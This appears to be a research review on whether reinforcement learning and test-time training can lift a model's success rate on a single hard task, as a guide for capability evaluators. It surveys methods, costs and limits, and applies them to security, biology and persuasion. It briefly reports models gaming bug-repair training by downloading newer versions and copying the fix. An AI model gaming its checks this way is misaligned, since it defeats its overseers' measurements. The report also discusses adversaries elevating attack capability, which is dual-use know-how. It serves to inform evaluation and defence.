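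Training is more useful when the real attempt can happen only once. In a contest, for example, each entrant might get one live session with an unfamiliar machine but unlimited practice on a simulator. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on the simulator is nearly useless in the live session. If training raises its success rate to 99%, and the simulator is faithful, the entrant will probably succeed. If the machine behaved exactly like the simulator, the entrant could replay a recorded success instead of training the model. Training is useful when the details differ, because the model then has to adapt what it learned rather than repeat a fixed sequence of steps. The puzzle results are somewhat encouraging here, since the models learned to switch even on an obstacle where they had never tried the switch during training.

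### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Much of the argument began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which found that every line of reasoning the trained model used was already present in the original. The trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts it solved a narrower range of problems than the original. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that most of the gains from training came on problems the original model could already solve within 16 attempts. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems lost through training are ones the original model solves only occasionally.

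Given enough attempts, a base model, fresh from pre-training, can solve more tool-use tasks than its finished version, even though pre-training contains few examples of using tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such pairs of published models on three tests of tool use. On a simulated shopping site, the finished Gemma-4-31B failed 44% of the tasks on all 128 attempts, while its base model failed 12%. The base model overtook the finished one after about three attempts.

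This comparison is imperfect because the developers' finishing also included training on examples, and because the researchers switched off the finished models' extended reasoning and gave the base models special software to help them use tools. Still, it matters for open weights. If a developer also publishes the base model, an adversary can start from that, and an evaluator who tests only the finished version may record no successes where the base model would have some.

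The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks that the original model seems unable to do at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles that no model could have seen before. Their four-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. The researchers then rewarded partial progress for a while before returning to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

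Clay and colleagues got a similar result on one competition mathematics problem. A binary reward raised the model's success rate from 4% to 10%, whereas a reward for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They conclude that the limit comes from binary rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Both experiments depend on knowing what partial progress looks like, and an adversary may not know this, though a puzzle's designer does.

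Evidence that a binary reward alone can add abilities is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. *BroRL* (2025) cites an earlier finding that long training runs can let a model solve a wider range of problems, and argues for more attempts per problem in each update.

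*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a small model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. The researchers had the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model's likely answers even more likely recovered none of the gain on these problems. So the training changed very little, but it led the model to make choices that the original would not normally have made.

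The dispute is partly about definitions. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking no answer is new to it. A problem that the original model fails 128 times may still have a success rate of up to 2.3%, and raising that to 90% counts as a new ability on one definition and as sharpening on another. The distinction doesn't matter to an adversary, and the lost range matters little to one who needs a single task done and still has the original weights. More importantly, both sides agree that a model learns nothing about a problem from a binary reward until one of its attempts succeeds, unless learning carries over from other problems.

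### Why equal starting rates can lead to different results

In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, the film quotation and the mathematics problem started at similar success rates, 3.5% and 3.9%. Binary-reward training raised the rate to 99.9% for the quotation but only 10% for the problem. The models were different, so this comparison proves little on its own, but a more systematic study points the same way.

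*Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,048 mathematics tasks while training a model on all of them with a binary reward. Among tasks with similar starting success rates, some improved steadily, some stayed flat, and some got worse. To check whether this was luck, the researchers trained the model again on two smaller sets that shared 256 tasks, and most of those tasks followed the same pattern each time.

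They also grouped tasks by starting success rate and split each group in half by how much the tasks improved after a short training run. Among tasks that started at about 17%, the more responsive half gained 29 percentage points on average and the other half gained 6. Among the hardest tasks, which started at about 0.15%, the gains were 11 points and 1 point. Sorting tasks by their gains is bound to produce some gap, but the repeated runs suggest that much of it is real. The short run covered only a small sample of the tasks, so most of these gains probably came from practice on other tasks, which makes the study indirect evidence about training on one target.

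A model can have a low success rate for different reasons. It might succeed once in 1,000 attempts because the task needs one unusual idea, after which the rest is easy. Or the task might need ten ordinary steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, which gives 1 in 1,024. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds, in a mathematical analysis, that training strengthens a correct step only if taking it makes final success sufficiently more likely. When the model is bad at the remaining steps, a correct step may not raise the chance of success enough, and training can settle on a wrong method even for a simple task.

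*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that in mixed training, progress on easier problems helps the model solve slightly harder ones. If the difficulty rises sharply, progress stalls for a long time and then comes suddenly. An adversary who trains only on the target task, with a pass-or-fail reward, has no easier problems to start from.

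## How a model can learn a task before its first success

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from until one of its attempts succeeds. Training can start earlier if the model is also given a score for an imperfect attempt, an error message, an easier version of the task or the opening lines of a known solution. Researchers have tried all of these on harmless mathematics, programming and puzzle problems.

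### Scoring and reusing imperfect solutions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the training method from the speed contest TTT-Discover. It suits tasks where a solution can be valid without being good enough, such as a program that works but runs too slowly. Success means beating a target, such as the best human time, but every valid solution earns a score. In the speed contest, the reward was inversely proportional to running time, and a program that gave wrong results earned zero.

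The method keeps an archive of solutions. For the speed contest, the archive began with a slow but working program that the researchers supplied. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The search program picks eight solutions from the archive as starting points.
2. The model receives the task description and one starting point, and writes a new solution. It does this 64 times for each starting point.
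3. The verifier scores the 512 new solutions, and the search program adds them to the archive.
4. The training program updates the weights once, through a LoRA add-on, and the altered model starts the next round.

Fifty rounds produce 25,600 attempts. Steps 1 and 4 differ from ordinary reinforcement learning because the adversary, or in this case the scientist, wants only one excellent solution.

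Ordinary training tries to raise the average reward. TTT-Discover instead tries to raise

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts from the same starting point, and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, the advantage of each attempt is

A = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average reward would give advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1, so training wouldn't push the model towards or away from the two attempts that earned 1. With β = 2, the formula gives −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and 2.10. Training then pushes the model away from those two attempts, and its push towards the best attempt is about twice as strong as it would be with the average subtracted.

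A large β makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal late in the run, when improvements are tiny. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting point. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is still zero, whatever β is. This means the formula alone can't start training on a pass-or-fail task with no successes, so the method relies on the graded reward to do that.

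To choose starting points, the search program ranks each archived solution s by

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution built directly from s, or the reward of s itself if the program has not yet built on it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, n(s) counts how often the program has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c is a constant. The first term favours solutions that have led to high rewards, and the second favours those the program has seldom built on. Similar rules in earlier work used the average reward instead of the best.

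One of the test problems was the Erdős minimum overlap problem, which dates from 1955. A solution splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B. For each number k, we count the pairs with a from A and b from B where a − b = k. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. For large n, the smallest achievable value is about c times n, where c is a constant whose exact value is unknown. Any construction proves an upper bound on c, and a smaller bound is better.

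| Method | Upper bound on c |
|---|---|
| Best human construction | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve, which searches with unchanged Gemini models | 0.380924 |
| gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, 25,600 attempts | 0.380906 |
| gpt-oss-120b with TTT-Discover | 0.380876 |
| Qwen3-8B with TTT-Discover | 0.380932 |

Without test-time training, gpt-oss-120b also beat both earlier records, and it beat AlphaEvolve by more than a third of the trained model's margin. An evaluator who made enough attempts without training the model would therefore have discovered that it could set a record. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell short of the human result even with training.

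The gap between the trained and unchanged models was far larger in the speed contest, where the trained model's program took 1,161 microseconds and the unchanged model's took 5,390. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They timed these programs with their own software, so the figures differ slightly from the official contest times.

| Starting points | Training | Best time (microseconds) |
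|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5,352 |
| None | Favours the best attempts | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | None | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | Raises the average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | Favours the best attempts | 1,203 |

Training achieved almost nothing when each attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by more than half without any training, but only training and reuse together beat the best human time of 1,371. Each row of the table is a single run on the same task, so the small differences may be due to chance.

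For an evaluator who wants to know what access to the weights adds, the fairer comparison is 2,061 against 1,203, rather than 5,390 against 1,161, because anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can paste in earlier solutions. The difference is smaller on some tasks. In removing noise from measurements of gene activity, OpenEvolve, a program that reuses solutions without training, scored 0.70 on one dataset and TTT-Discover scored 0.71. OpenEvolve did worse than plain sampling on the Erdős problem, but its prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut short.

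TTT-Discover did not always set a record. Its programs were no faster than the best human entry in a second speed contest, and AlphaEvolve kept the record on one of two inequalities from the same area of mathematics as the Erdős problem.

The second speed contest required AMD chips, but the researchers could not get enough of them, so they trained on timings from an Nvidia chip and hoped the programs would carry over to AMD's. In the first contest, programs from a model trained only on H100 timings also beat the best human entries on three other chips. A stand-in verifier can therefore work, though it won't always. For the gene-activity task, the score was also a stand-in, and Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

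### Training only a small guide

Training a large model is awkward, and a single reward has to cover both the idea behind a program and the quality of its code, so a good idea earns zero if the code has a bug. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs. A small model receives a summary of an earlier solution and its score, then describes a proposed change in ordinary language. A much larger model with fixed weights writes the program. The small model is trained with almost the same loop as TTT-Discover, but with 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600.

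The small model was usually Qwen3-8B, and the large one was GLM-5.2. One task, scored from 0 to 100, was to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly. The best human-written program scored 89.10.

| Set-up | Packing score | Speed contest (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guide, GLM-5.2 writes the program | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained guide, GLM-5.2 writes the program | 84.85 | 1,257 |
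| Trained Qwen3-8B writes the program itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

A larger guide, with 14 billion weights, reached 1,129 microseconds in the speed contest. This result is not directly comparable with TTT-Discover's 1,161 microseconds, because TTT-Discover's program took 1,262 microseconds when Jiang and colleagues ran it on their own system.

Most of the ability came from the large model. Training the guide added seven points in the packing task but improved the speed result by only 2.5%. When the researchers also gave the guide a summary of a second earlier solution, the packing score fell by almost ten points and the speed result improved by 5%. Because this detail affected the results at least as much as training did, two tasks are too few to establish how much training the guide helps.

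With gpt-oss-120b writing the programs, using a trained guide cost less than half as much as training gpt-oss-120b directly with TTT-Discover. The guide scored 83.19 on packing, compared with 83.72 for direct training. Some of the saving probably came from making fewer attempts.

The large model does not have to be open, which matters more for open-weight risk. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, to write the packing programs, and reached 85.32. An adversary could therefore train a small open model to direct a stronger closed one, although the company hosting the closed model could refuse the requests.

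### Learning from error messages

A verifier that passes or fails an attempt can often provide a reason too. For example, when a program crashes, the error message gives the line and the type of error. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced SDPO, a method that uses such messages to train a model even when every attempt has failed.

In one example from the paper, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that counts up to and including n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO puts this feedback into the prompt and runs the same model over the answer it has already written, recording how probable each token now looks. It does not ask for a new answer. The advantage of token yₜ is

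Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)],

where π is the probability under the model, x is the question and f is the feedback. The tokens that caused the count to include n become less probable once the feedback is in the prompt, so their advantages are negative. Most of the others hardly change. Training then moves the model towards the probabilities it gave with the feedback, and the next attempt starts without the feedback in the prompt. GRPO would have given every token in a failed answer the same advantage.

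The researchers tested SDPO on single questions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, using Qwen3-8B. A question counted as hard if the unchanged model had less than a 50% chance of solving it in 64 attempts, and very hard if the chance was below 3%. Nineteen questions were hard, including nine that were very hard. SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts. The researchers compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt. The table shows discovery@2,750, the chance of at least one success within 2,750 attempts.

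| Method | 9 very hard questions | All 19 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Feedback kept in the prompt | 35.6% | 68.4% |

The 53.2% figure covers only very hard questions that at least one of the three methods solved. If the researchers left out any others, SDPO's chance of solving a very hard question picked at random is lower than 53.2%.

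SDPO's lead over repeated sampling is also less secure than it looks. The researchers estimated the 41.5% for repeated sampling from 2,944 attempts at each question. The published average discovery times imply that the unchanged model succeeded once on each of four very hard questions and never on the other five. One success in 2,944 attempts gives an estimated pass@2,750 of 93.4%, and averaging four such estimates with five zeros gives 41.5%. One success on a fifth question would have raised the figure to 51.9%, almost level with SDPO.

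The results on one question are weak evidence that SDPO's training helped. SDPO solved it after 321 attempts, while neither of the other methods solved it in 2,750, but 321 was the fastest of five runs. The average was 1,987, with each failed run counted as 2,750, so the other four averaged about 2,400 and at least two of the five must have succeeded. If the unchanged model had a success rate of 1 in 7,000 and training did nothing, then about a third of the time the experiment would still show no success in 2,944 attempts without training and at least two successes in five runs of 2,750.

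The results on two easier questions are more convincing. SDPO solved them after an average of 24 and 28 attempts, while repeated sampling needed 327 and 368. Keeping the feedback in the prompt took 70 and 61 attempts, so the error messages clearly helped, with or without training. On eight of the 19 questions, SDPO was slower than repeated sampling, though sometimes only slightly. The paper's headline figure of three times fewer attempts applies only to the very hard questions, at the point where each method has a 22% chance of success. In average attempts to first success, SDPO was about 1.2 times as fast on the very hard questions and 1.3 times as fast on all 19.

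On the hard questions, the growing prompt filled up after roughly 840 attempts, and the oldest feedback then had to be dropped. Training the weights has no such limit, which may be why SDPO did better late in the run.

An adversary might get more out of SDPO than this test did. The researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning, which an adversary would probably leave on. They also found that in ordinary training on many programming questions, SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, though a model with 1.5 billion weights did better with GRPO. These results don't establish how SDPO would work on a single question with a much larger model, but the trend favours it.

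The feedback in these tests was unusually informative. For a wrong answer, it listed the input, the program's output and the correct output. An adversary whose verifier returns only "access denied", or nothing, would have much less information to train on.

### Partial credit for failed attempts

Partial credit is a simpler way to use the information a verifier provides. Sun and colleagues used an invented programming language for controlling a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Each puzzle has several test tapes, and the researchers used the share of tests passed as the partial reward.

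With this partial reward alone, the model soon passed more tests but levelled off after about 100 steps, still solving almost none of the puzzles completely. It then took 450 steps of pass-or-fail training to master them. The standard set-up made 768 attempts per step, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 successes in that time, enough for the model to learn from a pass-or-fail reward. The partial reward served to raise the rate of complete solutions from zero to a low level.

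In a harder family of puzzles in the same language, however, the model passed a few more tests and then stalled without solving any puzzles. The experiment also used 742 puzzles from one family for training and 100 others for testing, so it is closer to training across a field than to training on one target.

Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single mathematics problem, the one where rewarding intermediate steps worked much better than pass-or-fail rewards. Another language model checked each attempt for five intermediate results and gave larger rewards to attempts that got further. They repeated the experiment with a copy of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never reached the answer in 128 test attempts. An evaluator therefore can't infer from rising partial scores alone that a model is close to success.

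A crude partial score can also hold a model back. In the film quotation task, Clay and colleagues rewarded text for being close to the quotation, letter by letter. This took one small model to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the pass-or-fail reward. But for a model that already produced the quotation fairly often, pass-or-fail training worked better, probably because the partial score gave a near miss almost as much reward as the exact words.

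Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, seem to contradict all this. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a map of points joined by lines. Ten branches, each ten points long, led out from a central point, and the model had to write out the route from the centre to the end of a particular branch. It never succeeded with any of the four training methods they tried, including two that give credit for individual steps of reasoning.

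One of these, VinePPO, estimates the value of a step by running the model several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If the later continuations succeed more often, the step gets credit. If every continuation fails, both success rates are zero, so the step gets no credit.

For the other step-by-step method, the researchers had stronger models write the continuations. These models solved about 65% and 85% of the maps, so roughly half the steps or more now received some credit. The trained model still failed, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training, since a step that helps a strong model may be useless to a weak one.

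The two sets of results disagree less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues scored a program by running tests on it, and Clay and colleagues checked for known intermediate results. Both methods can score an attempt even if no attempt has succeeded. VinePPO calculates partial credit from later successes, so it can't give any when no attempt succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh did not try scoring the route itself, for example by counting the correct points before the first mistake. Their study gives good reason to doubt methods that derive partial credit from final success, but it provides little evidence about methods that measure progress directly.

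### Easier versions of the same task

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the large maps by adding smaller ones to the training data, without changing the algorithm or the pass-or-fail reward. Half the training maps now had five branches of five points. The model could sometimes solve these, and it was soon solving the large ones too.

The choice of small maps affected what the model learned. With two branches of five points, it learned to check two branches and then guess, which fails on a map with ten branches. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to go back and try another branch. When the researchers mixed all the sizes, the model learned the large maps without anyone having to pick the right size.

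The weaker of the two "stronger models" above solved about 65% of the large maps after training only on smaller ones, with five branches of five points. This matters for evaluation because an adversary may not need to train on the dangerous version of a task if an easier version is openly available.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with their factory puzzles. After some basic puzzles, they trained the model on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model went on to master the target family when the intermediate puzzles also involved matching patterns of colours, but it got stuck when they treated the colours as binary numbers.

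Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *POPE*. They trained a model with four billion weights on 256 hard mathematics problems, then repeated the training with 256 easier ones mixed in. With the easier problems included, the model progressed faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training mostly improves performance on problems that already earn rewards and neglects the others.

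They then trained on just two problems, one easy and one hard. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related one slowed it much less. This helps reconcile the studies, because all the maps require the same procedure on a larger or smaller scale, while two contest problems may have nothing in common except that both are mathematics. Easier problems seem to help only when they exercise the method that the target needs.

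An adversary with one target would therefore want easier versions of it. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, prompts a language model to write easier problems related to the one it has to solve, then trains on them with reinforcement learning. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result reflects the whole system, including its earlier training, so we can't tell from it how much the training on each problem contributed.

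Formal mathematics is an unusually good setting for this because AlphaProof writes proofs in a language that a computer can check, and the same checker works for every variant the model invents. In most other fields, someone has to build a test for each new variant. The variants may also be too easy, as the two-branch maps were, or have little to do with what makes the target hard.

### Hints from a known solution

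If part of a solution is already known, the model can start from there. Qu and colleagues collected mathematics problems that had written solutions but that their model had failed 128 times in a row. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of the solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening section shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with a pass-or-fail reward on an equal mix of problems with and without these hints.

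The model learned to solve some of the problems without the hint. With this method, called POPE, it solved about 10% more of the hard problems than with standard training, measured by pass@16. Training the model to imitate the written solutions worked less well. It either memorised them or lost its own way of reasoning without properly learning the reasoning in the solutions.

Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint helps a model work without one because the model often goes back over the hint as it works, and so practises reaching the same ideas from the beginning. They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing anything in the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as expected if their explanation is right.

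An adversary with one target doesn't need most of this method, because POPE begins by finding a hint that produces a success, and anyone who only wants the answer can stop there. The training helps if even the hinted attempts fail at first, or if the model will later face similar tasks without a hint. Many adversaries also won't have the opening of a solution to use as a hint.

Hints may be more useful to evaluators, who often wrote the task and know how to complete it. If a model scores zero when it starts from the beginning but usually finishes when given the first quarter of the solution, the evaluator knows roughly where the obstacle is. An adversary then only needs to get past that quarter, through training, luck or help from someone who knows how.

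### What each method needs

For each method, the table lists what an adversary would have to supply besides the model and computing power, and some cases where the method failed or gained little.

| Method | What the adversary must supply | Where it failed or gained little |
|---|---|---|
| Graded reward with reuse | A valid first solution and a score that improves with quality | Second speed contest, where it did not beat the best human entry; almost no gain without reuse |
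| Small trained guide | The same, and a strong model that will carry out the guide's proposals | Small model writing whole programs by itself |
| Error messages | Feedback that explains what went wrong, and a model able to use it | Model with 1.5 billion weights; slower than repeated sampling on eight of 19 questions |
| Partial credit | A measure of progress that does not depend on final success | Harder family of factory puzzles; model trained to avoid the answer |
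| Easier versions | Variants that need the same method as the target, with a way to check each one | Maps with only two branches; unrelated mathematics problems |
| Hints | The opening of a correct solution | Less carry-over to unhinted problems when the model could not go back over the hint |

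## Deciding which dangerous tasks an adversary could train on

A model may score zero on hundreds of dangerous tasks before release, and few evaluators could afford to train it on all of them. Four questions help to pick out the tasks where training would help an adversary most:

1. Can the adversary check success cheaply and correctly?
2. Can they reset or copy the task, so that the model can keep trying from the same starting point?
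3. Does a failed attempt earn partial credit or return useful feedback?
4. Does success on a practice copy carry over to the real target?

Evaluators should do trial training runs first on tasks where all four answers are yes. If nobody can check success, the adversary has no reliable reward to train on. If the real task allows only one try, all the training has to happen on a copy, so the quality of the copy is crucial. If all failures look alike, training can't begin until the model occasionally succeeds, so the evaluator should first make more attempts to find a rare success.

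Evaluators should consider whether the adversary they are worried about could check the results of a task well enough to train on it. A government with its own laboratories can check results that a small safety team can't.

### Checking success

Wei and colleagues argue that security tasks come with perfect verifiers, because an intruder usually knows at once whether they have gained access or found the hidden data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, suggests that success is sometimes harder to verify. Xiaomi trained its models to reproduce known software flaws. The model receives a program and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A crash is easy to detect, but a large program can crash in dozens of ways, so the checker has to confirm that the described flaw caused the crash.

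One common check runs an input on both the flawed program and the repaired one, and accepts the input if only the flawed program crashes. This check rejects correct answers when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Language models used as judges gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi settled on a fixed rule that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report. An adversary looking for a new flaw has no such report, though they may not care which flaw they find.

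Attempts can be expensive even when checking them is cheap. According to *SelfOp* (2026), one pass through CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks of this kind, costs about $3,000, or roughly $2 per attempt. At that price, 25,600 attempts at a single flaw would cost about $51,000, compared with around $500 for the whole training run in the speed contest.

### When the checker is wrong

Training strengthens whatever earns the reward. If the checker has a gap, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi asked its models to repair bugs in old versions of programs, and some models downloaded a newer version and copied the repair. The company then had an AI agent search the training tasks for shortcuts, and it found many that had not come up in training. Xiaomi fixed these and repeated the search, which kept turning up others, until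 the agent could find no more.

Copying a published solution spoils an evaluation but would suit an adversary, who only wants the task done. An adversary has more to fear from a checker that accepts failures. Let p be the model's true success rate and f the chance that the checker accepts a failed attempt. If the checker accepts every real success, the share of accepted attempts that are real is

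p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, 92% of the accepted attempts are real successes, and training should work well. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of the accepted attempts are real successes. Training would mostly reward failures, and if those failures have something in common, the model will produce more of them. So the tasks on which a model scores close to zero need the most accurate checker.

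The adversary can still use a poor checker as a filter. In the same example, 10,000 attempts would yield about 101 accepted ones, including one real success on average. An adversary who can run a hundred proper tests could find that success without training the model. A flawed checker is therefore less of a problem for an adversary with one target than for a developer, who needs a model that works reliably afterwards.

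### What a few dollars added to a resettable task

Wei and colleagues published the most direct study of this kind of improvement in May 2025. They build on their distinction between environments that an attacker can reset and stateful ones, and list five ways to improve an agent, meaning a model together with the software that lets it run commands:

- make more attempts;
- allow more rounds of commands and replies in each attempt;
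- have the model read its last failed attempt and write advice to add to the next prompt;
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks, which they call self-training;
- have the model redesign the software that directs its work, and keep the version that does best on practice tasks.

Only self-training changes the weights. Repeated attempts and advice between attempts require an environment that the attacker can reset. The other three can help even when the attacker has only one try at the real target.

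The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 90 security exercises written for high-school students. The researchers set aside 54 for practice and 36 for testing. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model solved 58% of the test exercises on average. The researchers then raised the success rate to over 81% within a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36, or about a dollar per test exercise.

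Writing advice between attempts produced the largest gain, even though the budget covered at most 15 attempts per exercise with this method, compared with up to 33 plain attempts.

Self-training used 33 successful attempts, all from a single run through the practice exercises. After five passes over these attempts, the model did better on the test exercises than the original, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, its answers became less varied and it gained less from repeated attempts. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for only three attempts at each exercise. This training time is fixed and would take up little of a larger budget, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for an adversary who has one.

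Much of the headline gain came from repeated attempts, since the 58% is for one attempt and the best methods had many. The exercises were also easy, and the model could already solve most of them. The researchers didn't train the model on any of the test exercises. Self-training used separate ones, and the advice didn't change the weights. The study is good evidence that a fixed test of a resettable task understates what an adversary can do for a few dollars, but it doesn't show that training can make a model succeed at a task on which it previously scored zero.

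Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving. Newer tests suggest this could take a very large budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks. Their performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, and it showed no sign of levelling off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also reports that success on attack exercises rises steadily with spending.

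Even when an adversary can reset a long task, many short attempts may not be the best use of its money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a changing environment, such as a computer it can modify. They call these tasks "stateful", but in a different sense from Wei and colleagues, since the tester can still start each attempt afresh.

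### Milestones and realistic copies

Security researchers have begun to produce both practice copies and partial credit automatically. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 simulated networks from known software flaws. In each network, an attacker has to break into three machines in order, and a verifier records each success. The researchers gave the model Kimi-K3 only an entry address and a goal, and examined 1,083 of its attempts. It finished 15% of them, reached at least one milestone in another 31%, and made no progress in 54%. A pass-or-fail reward would score the last two groups the same, while a milestone reward would credit the partial progress. The researchers suggest using these records for training but did not test whether that helps.

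*Mastermind* (2026) uses milestones in training. It applies a version of GRPO to the task of reproducing software flaws, with graded feedback on progress. Training does not update the model that carries out the work.

Setting milestones requires knowing which steps count as progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner et al., 2026) took its milestones from published solutions to security exercises, and the best model tested reached 35% of them on average. An adversary attacking a target that nobody has solved would have to guess the milestones. This may be fairly easy in a network, where gaining access to another machine is usually progress, but in other fields a plausible milestone may not bring the adversary any closer to the goal.

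*RangeFactory* also reports tests on 200 networks assembled from flaws that an agent had already exploited one by one and that seemed compatible. Of these, 190 started up properly, but the agent completed the whole attack in only 120, even with instructions for each step and some retries. So an adversary who has practised every step separately may still fail when the steps have to work together.

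In another comparison, the attack stayed the same but the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50. Each of the four tested models' success rates fell by around ten percentage points, and the typical number of actions rose by 51% to 74%. This loss is fairly modest, but these networks had no defenders who noticed the intrusion and responded.

### How the answers differ between fields

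The table applies the four questions to some broad types of task. The entries for laboratory biology and persuasion are judgements, not experimental findings.

| Type of task | Cheap, correct check | Reset or copy | Partial credit or feedback | Carry-over to the real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software anyone can download | Usually, with care | Yes, exact copies | Error reports, milestones | Good if the target runs the same version |
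| Breaking into a live network | Usually | Only as a simulation | Milestones in the simulation | Uncertain, especially against active defenders |
| Laboratory biology | Slow, costly and often ambiguous | Repeatable, at full cost each time | Measurements, after a delay | Poor from written tests alone |
| Computational biology | Cheap for a computed score | Yes | Often a continuous score | Unknown until someone does an experiment |
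| Persuasion | Quick for clicks, slow for beliefs | New people, but not the same person again | Ratings and replies | Uncertain from simulated people |
| AI research | Cheap for faster code, costly for new training methods | Yes | Usually a continuous score | Uncertain from small experiments to large ones |

The case for a training test is clearest when the target is software that anyone can download, because the adversary can practise on the target itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may also be able to use an open-weight AI model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. They can then practise without the closed model's provider watching.

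Time is the main obstacle to training on laboratory biology. The training run in the speed contest had 50 rounds of 512 attempts, and each round's results had to arrive before the next could start. If every attempt needed a week-long experiment, 50 rounds would take about a year, even in a laboratory that could run 512 experiments at once. At $100 each, the experiments would cost $2.56 million. The rewards would also be unreliable, since an experiment can fail through clumsy technique even if the plan was sound. An adversary could use fewer attempts, but the model would then have less to learn from.

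A simulator or a model acting as judge could remove the delay, but the adversary would then be training the model to satisfy a substitute for the experiment, and would face the problem of false acceptances described above. A simulator is usually most reliable for cases like those its makers checked, and training may push the model towards unusual cases that happen to score well. The more realistic danger may be that the adversary uses the simulator as a filter, to reduce thousands of candidate plans to a number that a laboratory can test. An evaluator who concludes that the need for physical experiments rules out training should still ask how good a filter the adversary has.

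Most written biology tests measure a narrower skill than succeeding in the laboratory. Wallace and colleagues describe most of theirs as benign proxies for key steps. To create practice material with known answers, they had another model insert errors into published laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. The trained model still did worse than human experts on this kind of problem. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model could find errors in written protocols.

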